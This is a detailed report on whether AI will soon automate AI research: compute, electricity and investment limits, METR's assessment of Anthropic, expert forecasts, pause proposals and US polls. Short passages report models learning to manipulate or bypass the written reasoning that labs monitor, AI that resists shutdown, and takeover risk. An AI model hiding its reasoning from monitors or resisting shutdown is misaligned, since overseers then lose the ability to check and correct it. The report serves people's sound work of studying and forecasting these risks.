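The need for human checks is a weak guarantee that progress will stay slow because, unlike a shortage of chips, it is partly a matter of choice. A laboratory under pressure could quickly remove this limit by checking less, and progress might be faster for a while.

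Other tasks, such as deciding which research direction is worth a year of work, may take longer to automate. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Davidson and colleagues (2026) that such tasks need not prevent explosive growth if AI automates the rest of software and hardware research quickly enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain or how much they will slow the rest of the research.

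### Chips, electricity and money

The world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. AI already helps design chips, but new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, so a feedback loop through hardware is much slower than one through software.

Genewein and colleagues give figures that show how much progress depends on that growth. Computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Multiplying them gives the growth of effective computing power, which counts a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra chips. In the table, pace means how often effective computing power doubles:

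| What keeps growing | Yearly growth in effective computing power | Pace compared with all three |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, hardware quality and algorithms | 11-fold | 100% |
| Hardware quality and algorithms | 4.5-fold | 62% |
| Algorithms alone | 3-fold | 45% |

If laboratories had only the chips they have now, algorithms would need to improve 2.2 times as fast to make up for the lost growth in hardware and maintain the present pace of AI progress. This assumes that algorithms can keep improving without more chips for experiments, so the real loss of progress could be larger.

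Electricity could slow the growth of computing capacity. If chips do 1.5 times as much computing per unit of electricity each year, matching their yearly improvement per dollar, then 3.3-fold annual growth in capacity requires 2.2 times as much electricity each year, or more than ten times as much after three years. Local opposition to data centres is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion.

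Investment can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long either. At that rate, spending that started at 1% of an economy would exceed the whole economy in just over five years if the economy did not grow. Investment could reach its limit much sooner, because laboratories rely largely on investors, who can change their minds, rather than on revenue.

Cunningham and colleagues, however, report that AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, slightly faster than investment. Genewein and colleagues think current trends might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, citing investment in energy and very large data centres. Better software also gets more out of existing chips, so progress could accelerate for some time before a shortage of new chips stopped it.

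### What METR found at Anthropic

*Interconnects' Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction of this kind will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, even with AI models at the centre of development. This is reasonable if each gain in research speed meets a new obstacle. But Anthropic's recent scores have risen faster than its earlier trend, so any friction there has not yet prevented an acceleration.

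METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on confidential data, found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. In a passage that thezvi quotes, METR warns that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that "we are not confident in our current assessment".

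Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine the reasoning. The analysis might have explained how the company gets more from its experiments. Outsiders would need to know this to judge whether small experiments can replace large ones.

METR's finding is still the best evidence that none of those four limits is about to stop Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence that they aren't already slowing the company down. If staff are anywhere near 12 times as productive, something other than the speed of their work is limiting the overall pace to about 2 times. A shortage of computing power for experiments could do that without preventing further progress.

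The finding also covers only one company for one year, and a shortage of new chips or data centres could take longer than that to appear. METR's list of limits does not include electricity, money or the time people need to check results.

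## What experts expect and where they disagree

After METR's report on Anthropic, some forecasters changed their predicted dates by years, while other experts remained unconvinced that recursive self-improvement is near. Experts disagree about whether AI will soon do nearly all AI research, and whether progress will then keep accelerating. Someone can expect full automation of that research in 2027 and still doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow.

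### Largely autonomous improvement within a few years

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that internal results give him a "strong expectation that this speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". He argues that AI has become more intelligent as laboratories trained it on larger computers, with new algorithms largely discovered along the way, and that automated research would be another way to turn computing power into intelligence. He expects systems to drive more of their own development over the next few years but gives no date. Outsiders can't examine the results he relies on.

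Anthropic has been more specific, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term for systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this into a testable claim and judged it unlikely to come true, but gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all. In August 2026, Anthropic's own index showed no area of research in which Claude worked with full autonomy, so progress would have to be very fast for the prediction to come true.

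The shortest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They reached the 2027 date by several methods:

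| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in AI's share of Anthropic's research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's contribution per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's current estimate | February 2027 |

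The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. Benjamin Todd's similar forecast, which thezvi quotes, also extrapolates from Anthropic's figures. Todd predicts that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, is less certain. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), he estimates about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. He thinks every obstacle already has a solution that only needs refining. Clune co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build such a system, so he has a financial interest in the idea, although his two-year estimate is modest for a founder.

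### Acceleration that may stay limited

Tom Davidson, who worked on one of the growth models, agrees that full automation is closer than he thought but is much less sure about an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links and considers what METR's findings imply for each:

1. **Better models supply more research labour.** This link is much stronger than he used to think, because labour seems to have grown a lot for the improvement in the models.
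2. **More labour increases total research effort.** He thinks this link is only slightly stronger. METR's findings count against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. They don't test the more moderate view that computing power will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace.
3. **More effort produces better models.** This link is a bit stronger than he thought, because some of the recent speed-up seems to have come from progress getting easier.

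Davidson concludes that whether software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration "could still go either way". Even on the moderate view, a laboratory limited to four times its historical pace could make 20 years of progress in five. Lifland and colleagues support their forecast by citing a simple model of Davidson's in which superintelligence arrives in about a year. But that result assumes that software improvements alone are enough, which Davidson considers unresolved.

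Company data and economics also give reasons for caution. Ramez Naam found that agents at OpenAI and Google were reliable only on real tasks lasting minutes, and that the length of task OpenAI's agents could do reliably had grown slowly since June. The nine economists who modelled the loop thought that in mid-2026 it was probably too weak to sustain itself, though it was getting stronger.

An older essay, Am I Stronger Yet's *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, argues that every recursive process in the Earth's history has eventually reached a limit. That is a good reason to expect a limit, but it doesn't show where the limit is, and AI could improve enormously before reaching it. The essay makes a better argument from economics, which is that if junior-level coding were holding up progress, companies could have hired more junior programmers. That was a fair point about the tools of the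 time, but AI now does much more than junior-level coding.

### Doubts about language models and about the term

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) accepts that models have become much better at some tasks but denies that this puts them on a path to improving themselves. Training with automatic rewards makes models better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, and benchmarks mostly consist of such tasks. Progress in code and mathematics therefore doesn't show that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

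He also asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Every automated loop replaces human judgement with some signal, such as a test result, and each signal works only for a particular task. He thinks a loop needs variety, which many copies of one model don't supply. In a closed loop, the copies converge on the same kinds of task, which he compares to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

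Salvaggio's main evidence is the experiment with two unpublished NeurIPS papers, in which the agents responded poorly to feedback and didn't abandon approaches that had clearly failed. He rejects the explanation that this was only a weakness of the models of the time, but two projects aren't enough to show that the weakness is permanent.

The objection about checkable tasks is strong, and METR limits its own claim to well-specified tasks for a similar reason. The question about the "self" is less damaging because the loop involves a whole laboratory rather than a single program.

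Gary Marcus's objection to time horizons, that succeeding half the time is not the same as being reliable, supports the same doubts. Zitong Yang shares them. He wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI when he spoke to Schlak, but he is unsure whether models will ever improve themselves autonomously. He argues that the loop may stop after one round if an AI can't tell whether its latest change is good.

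### What 22 authors agreed on

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors from several of these camps. They include Pachocki, Clune, Davidson, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

They agree that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They say some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. They describe the evidence as preliminary and partly mixed, and they don't predict an intelligence explosion. They say productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold needed for one, but newer systems are probably approaching it.

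Their most striking calculation uses Ho and Whitfill's estimates, based on counts of published papers, that returns to research effort are between 1.2 and 1.9. If returns stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about 18 months. But Ho and Whitfill's other method put returns just below 1, so the calculation illustrates a possible explosion but is weak evidence that one is likely.

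The paper focuses more on the consequences of an intelligence explosion than on when one might happen. For example, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. A company or government with much better AI than its rivals might also escape the usual checks on its power. The paper recommends that governments get more information from the laboratories, develop ways to slow or steer an explosion, and prepare for one before it begins. Laboratories would report, among other figures, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, which would also help settle the dispute over returns to research.

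### What surveys of researchers have found

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 people. Researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The survey therefore probably missed many of the people who have seen the most automation, though they also have the most to gain from it.

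In surveys, researchers estimated when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 over those eight years.

A much smaller survey asked about recursive self-improvement directly. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports. It described a system that helps create a better version of itself, which can continue the process with little human involvement. The answers were widely spread:

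| When such a system will exist | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It already exists | 26.2% |
| Within two years | 21.4% |
| In 3 to 25 years | 35.0% |
| Never | 2.9% |

The estimate that a quarter of researchers think such a system exists would have a margin of error of about eight points even in a random sample of 103 people. The result is still surprising, because RAND's researchers found no publicly disclosed system that designs its own successor. Some respondents may have counted any AI that helps build AI. In the same survey, 52.4% thought artificial general intelligence would require a fundamental discovery, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough.

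The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel of AI experts, along with experienced forecasters and the public, for specific, measurable predictions and later checks their accuracy, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert on the panel thought AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The experts disagreed much more about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them gave this an 81% chance, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

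Answers to one of the panel's questions could be badly misleading if read as the probability of rapid progress. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, points out that the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events in 2030. A forecaster who was certain that the panel would split 30%, 50% and 20% would answer "20%" for rapid progress, even if she thought there was no chance of it becoming the panel's most common choice.

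Interviews give a better idea of people's reasoning, but from a less representative sample. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from other companies and nonprofits. Some had published on self-improvement, and some had been recommended by other participants, so the group probably took the subject more seriously than the field as a whole.

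Twenty of the 25 researchers said automated AI research was one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI gets very good at coding, then takes on parts of research, and finally runs whole research cycles. They disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at AI companies were. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as growth that sustains itself and no longer needs people, though these two conditions need not occur together.

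### Why the dates lie decades apart

Much of the spread in dates comes from what each forecast is about:

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Automation of AI research projects that last months | Mid-2028 if some trends continue |
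| Clune, July 2026 | Self-improving AI | 50% chance within five years |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2098 |

AI Impacts' two questions give the clearest evidence of how much wording matters. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks, but it is 56 years later. The 2023 survey also had a large gap, with dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Wording alone can shift researchers' answers by more than the time between the AI Futures forecast and 2042.

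Some of the disagreement would probably remain even if everyone used the same definition. Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, which is more than a decade earlier than the AI Impacts survey's date for every task. Part of the difference could be that "every task" includes physical work, and part could be that the survey's respondents answered before most of the developments of 2025 and 2026.

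Forecasters also assume different conditions. The AI Futures Project decided in August 2026 to forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Such a forecast has to be earlier than one that allows for new laws, a war or a voluntary pause. OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated researcher is a target rather than a forecast.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

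The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and an intelligence explosion follows in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median estimate had already moved to 2028 and other members of the team had later medians. It suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

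Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions since then:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, with the scenario | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | AI that a company would keep over its human software engineers | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | End of 2028 |
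| November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

The rows aren't fully comparable because the milestones changed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than AI Futures Project's previous model had. A large part of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before full automation. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of the delay. METR's report suggests that the December 2025 revision was wrong to lower its estimate of the research speedup.

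In August 2026 the group estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. It admitted some clear misses. The Chinese government had apparently not consolidated the country's AI projects, and security at the leading American laboratories was worse than the scenario had assumed. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts objected that an earlier score of 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmarks and data centres, while the productivity gain from AI was only 17% of the predicted level. The reply there was that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI's effect on research, previously the measure furthest behind, was five months ahead of the scenario, and this had become the main reason for shorter forecasts.

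The August forecast also shows why agreement between methods can be misleading. One of its three methods assumed that the speed-up AI gives to coding, minus 1, doubles at a constant rate. The time until AI can take over coding is then:

months = doubling time × log₂((required speed-up − 1) / (current speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Changing one guess at a time gives very different dates:

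| Current speed-up | Doubling time | Months needed | Date, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 | Late 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 | Autumn 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The 1.04 is Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, and the 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey. All three of the group's methods gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But the same few people had chosen the inputs, and they acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards results that confirmed their views. Less than three months later, METR's estimate implied a speed-up that had a probability below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the model.

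Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also had to revise his expectations. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he thought that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough that departed from existing trends. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had exceeded his expectations, and that Opus 4.6 had then exceeded them again. His forecast of how much AI would accelerate progress in 2026 was also well below METR's estimate.

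In 2025, 17 of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI companies to increasingly keep their most capable coding and research systems for internal use. By October 2026, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic had three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. This only partly confirms the forecast, because the models may have been unreleased only temporarily.

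### Who changed their minds in November

The AI Futures Project published its revised forecasts five days after METR's report. Eli Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Brendan Halstead's change was just as large. In August he had given a 60% chance that AI would replace human coders by January 2030. He now expected AI to replace human researchers, a harder task, in 2027.

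*Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has published new predictions in which he expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Salvaggio quotes, thinks AI is a couple of months from matching the best human AI researchers and will match the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. His predictions put up to about three years between those milestones, which is fast but much slower than some versions of an intelligence explosion.

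Zvi Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly, because he thought the laboratories' earlier statements already pointed the same way. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility.

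His caution seems justified. Suppose a forecaster gave such a large speed-up a 4% chance, and an assessment like METR's would report one 90% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, the forecaster should raise that chance to about 16%. Anyone who now treats the speed-up as established must have had other evidence, or must trust METR's assessment much more than their old model. Trusting METR more is reasonable, since the old model had little data behind it, but it makes the new forecasts depend heavily on an estimate whose main evidence Anthropic redacted.

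### The points that divide them

Research judgement probably matters most. If AI can learn to choose good questions and recognise failed approaches, Salvaggio's objection is much weaker. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited by the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 judged research as well as human experts did. But the test used tasks with verifiable answers, so it doesn't fully answer the objection that models improve mainly where answers are easy to check. Repeating the NeurIPS experiment with newer models and more projects would be a better test.

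Experts also disagree about computing power. Pachocki says that important algorithmic progress tends to come with more computing power. If so, AI researchers limited to existing chips might find far fewer improvements than the most explosive forecasts require. Davidson raises the same possibility as a reason for caution. Pachocki doesn't base his expectation on a fixed supply of chips, because OpenAI plans to keep expanding its supply, so he and Davidson could both be right.

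Oversight could become another limit. Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on whether laboratories can monitor their models. OpenAI does this largely by reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable as models get better at manipulating that reasoning and at working without it. Halstead has suggested that unreliable or misaligned behaviour might also hold back automated coding. If they are right, better safety methods could make self-improvement faster as well as safer, because laboratories could give agents more freedom.

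### Calls to slow down

Some of the people who expect self-improvement soonest also want to delay it. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed. In the same essay, he wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) because this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Kahn reports that the company admitted it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI".

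On 12 September Amodei called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was not enough. He argues in Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop on their own. A company that stopped alone might fall behind, but it could slow its own riskiest work without anyone's agreement. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September.

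The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed Irving and 11 other current and former AI lab employees on video. Irving put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found participants through its own contacts, and safety staff are overrepresented, so the interviews don't show what typical employees think. Surveys suggest that concern is wider. Playtech reports that almost 40% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it.

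After METR's report, the demands became stronger. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, or at least much slower development, followed by an international agreement. Christiano also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

By the end of November, OpenAI had proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, with companies having to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity:

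perplexity = exp(average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens))

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Perplexity is hard to change by training for a particular exam, but it mainly reflects pretraining, so a model could become much better at research through later training or a better scaffold without its perplexity improving. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would have to detect those gains. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

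A slowdown would also make the forecasts for 2027 harder to judge. Most of those with the shortest timelines assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If laboratories paused and no superhuman AI researcher appeared, forecasters could say that this assumption had not held, while sceptics could say that no such system would have appeared anyway. Laboratories could help settle the dispute by publishing how capable their internal models were when they paused and which of the expected gains had already appeared.

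## What the public believes about self-improving AI

Much of the evidence on public opinion about recursive self-improvement is indirect, coming from polls about AI becoming smarter than people, the pace of AI development and loss of control over AI. Someone could expect superintelligence without having heard of a loop in which AI improves AI, for example because they assume human engineers will keep making progress. These polls also covered only Americans, and opinion in other countries may well differ.

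### Awareness of the idea

Many people heard about self-improving AI as part of a warning. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Conitzer credits Coxon's viral post with bringing such questions to a broader audience. A few days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban AI that can surpass human cognition and resist being shut down, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

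A viral post doesn't show what share of the population has heard of recursive self-improvement, or how many of them could describe it. Asking people directly might not show this either, because what they say they know about AI can differ from what they do know. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tested people's knowledge of current systems and found that those who called themselves advanced or expert tended to have views similar to those of people with low test scores.

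Many people also have little experience of AI. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult US citizens from its opt-in panel between 31 March and 2 April, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. In that survey, 26% said they never used AI tools, and only 18% said they used them at least daily.

### How likely people think it is

YouGov also asked how likely it was that AI would "eventually become more intelligent than people". A small majority said that AI already was (10%) or that this was very or somewhat likely (44%), while 27% called it unlikely and 19% weren't sure.

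Two other questions are closer to self-improvement, because a loop needs AI that is good at programming and at research. YouGov asked how AI compares with people who do these things professionally, and how it will compare a decade from now:

| AI compared with professionals | Creating software, now | Creating software, in ten years | Scientific research, now | Scientific research, in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
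| Better | 34% | 37% | 26% | 28% |
| About equal | 20% | 18% | 17% | 19% |
| Worse | 24% | 23% | 39% | 33% |
| Not sure | 23% | 22% | 19% | 20% |

About a third of respondents think AI already creates software better than professionals do, which is a generous assessment. Yet as a group they expect almost no change over the next ten years. The share who rate AI "much better" than people is only two percentage points higher for software, and three for research, when the question is about ten years from now instead of today. Each respondent rated a random selection of skills, so about 750 people answered each item, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. If many people believed that AI would soon be improving itself, the ratings for ten years from now should be much higher than the ratings for today.

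Americans don't seem to have become more impressed with AI as the models improved, either. In their annual survey, Gallup and Bentley University found that attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026, especially among young adults, after improving for two years. The share who said AI does better than people rose in only one area, helping students with homework, and only from 26% to 29%.

### How soon the public expects progress

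The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events), and about 1,400 members of the public. Many in this last group were especially engaged participants in earlier studies, and the institute reweights the group's answers to match the US population. Its members have probably thought harder about the questions than typical poll respondents.

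Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Another asked for the longest such time horizon by the end of 2026. The last column below works out how often the horizon would have to double to connect the two median answers:

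| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 7.8 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 3.2 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 1.7 years |

If the 80% horizon kept doubling every five months, as METR's 50% horizon has, it would go from 3 hours to 8 in about seven months. All three groups' forecasts therefore imply that progress will slow greatly, and the public's forecast implies that it will nearly stop. Respondents may not have intended this, since few people calculate doubling times to check their answers against each other. Still, an answer of 2037 is very hard to reconcile with a belief that AI is about to accelerate its own development.

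The short-term forecasts were out of date almost immediately. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's median for the end of the year. (Naam later put the same model at about 4 hours, which would exceed all three medians.)

On other questions, the public was much closer to the experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a November and December 2025 survey designed around the possibility that AI-driven research leads to an explosion of capabilities. The public expected the capacity of very large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 83 gigawatts by the end of 2030, while experts expected 92. The public's median date for three companies with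 at most five employees to each be worth $10 billion was 2031, compared with 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters.

A one-year difference is too small to mean much, and a company's value depends on investors as well as on what AI can do. But the public expects nearly the same investment and much less capable AI by 2030. The data-centre forecasts suggest that it doesn't see a halt in building as the reason AI will fall short.

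Since 2025, experts and superforecasters have raised their forecasts of AI's impact more than the public has, widening the gap between them. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the institute asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The gap between the public and the superforecasters doubled in nine months, from 0.32 to 0.64 levels.

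### Fear and its place among other worries

People can fear an event that they consider unlikely, and they can fear it less than other things that they expect to affect them sooner. YouGov's spring survey helps to separate these attitudes because it drew on one sample. While 54% thought that AI was or would probably become more intelligent than people, 45% were at least somewhat concerned that it would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Only 18% were very concerned, which is far below the figures for more familiar problems:

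| Possible effect of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading fake video and audio | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 23% | 10% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 31% | 8% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 28% | 13% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 27% | 18% |

YouGov asked about extinction separately from a list of 15 other effects of AI. Each effect on the list worried at least 65% of respondents, at least 20 points more than extinction did. The result for human oversight may be the most relevant to self-improvement, since AI that improved itself in a fully closed loop would leave people out of the decisions. But some respondents were probably thinking of computers that reject loan or job applications.

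Worry about survival seems higher in polls from September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. Of those surveyed, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

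Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about a machine takeover. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes the same order of concern in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16–18 September.

People can worry about both losing their jobs to AI and losing control of it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, says his first concern is losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brings up the film *Terminator*. The article reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents could rate every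 goal as very important, so the answers don't show which goal they would give up if they had to choose.

The public's fear also doesn't match its forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked for the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The public's median was 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The public therefore considered even an event far smaller than human extinction less likely than not.

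Experts gave higher estimates of such harm than the public did, but they were also more optimistic about AI overall. In the spring panel survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. The public was less likely to expect AI to improve problem-solving (48.6%, compared with 72.7% of experts) or how people make difficult decisions (36.9%, compared with 58.3%). About two thirds of both the public and experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Most of these differences would make sense if the public expects AI to be less powerful, and so to do both less good and less harm.

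The size of the gap in optimism between experts and the public depends on the poll. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade. In YouGov's spring poll, which set no time limit, 31% expected a positive effect on society. Compared with the experts' 57.5%, the public is about 15 to 40 points less optimistic. The public panel's unusually engaged members and the polls' different time limits and answer options may partly explain that range.

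### What people want done

Most Americans want slower development and more rules. In the AP-NORC poll, published in October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% said "too fast" in an Economist/YouGov poll from May. Pollsters use different samples and questions, so the lower October figure doesn't show that opinion has softened. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare.

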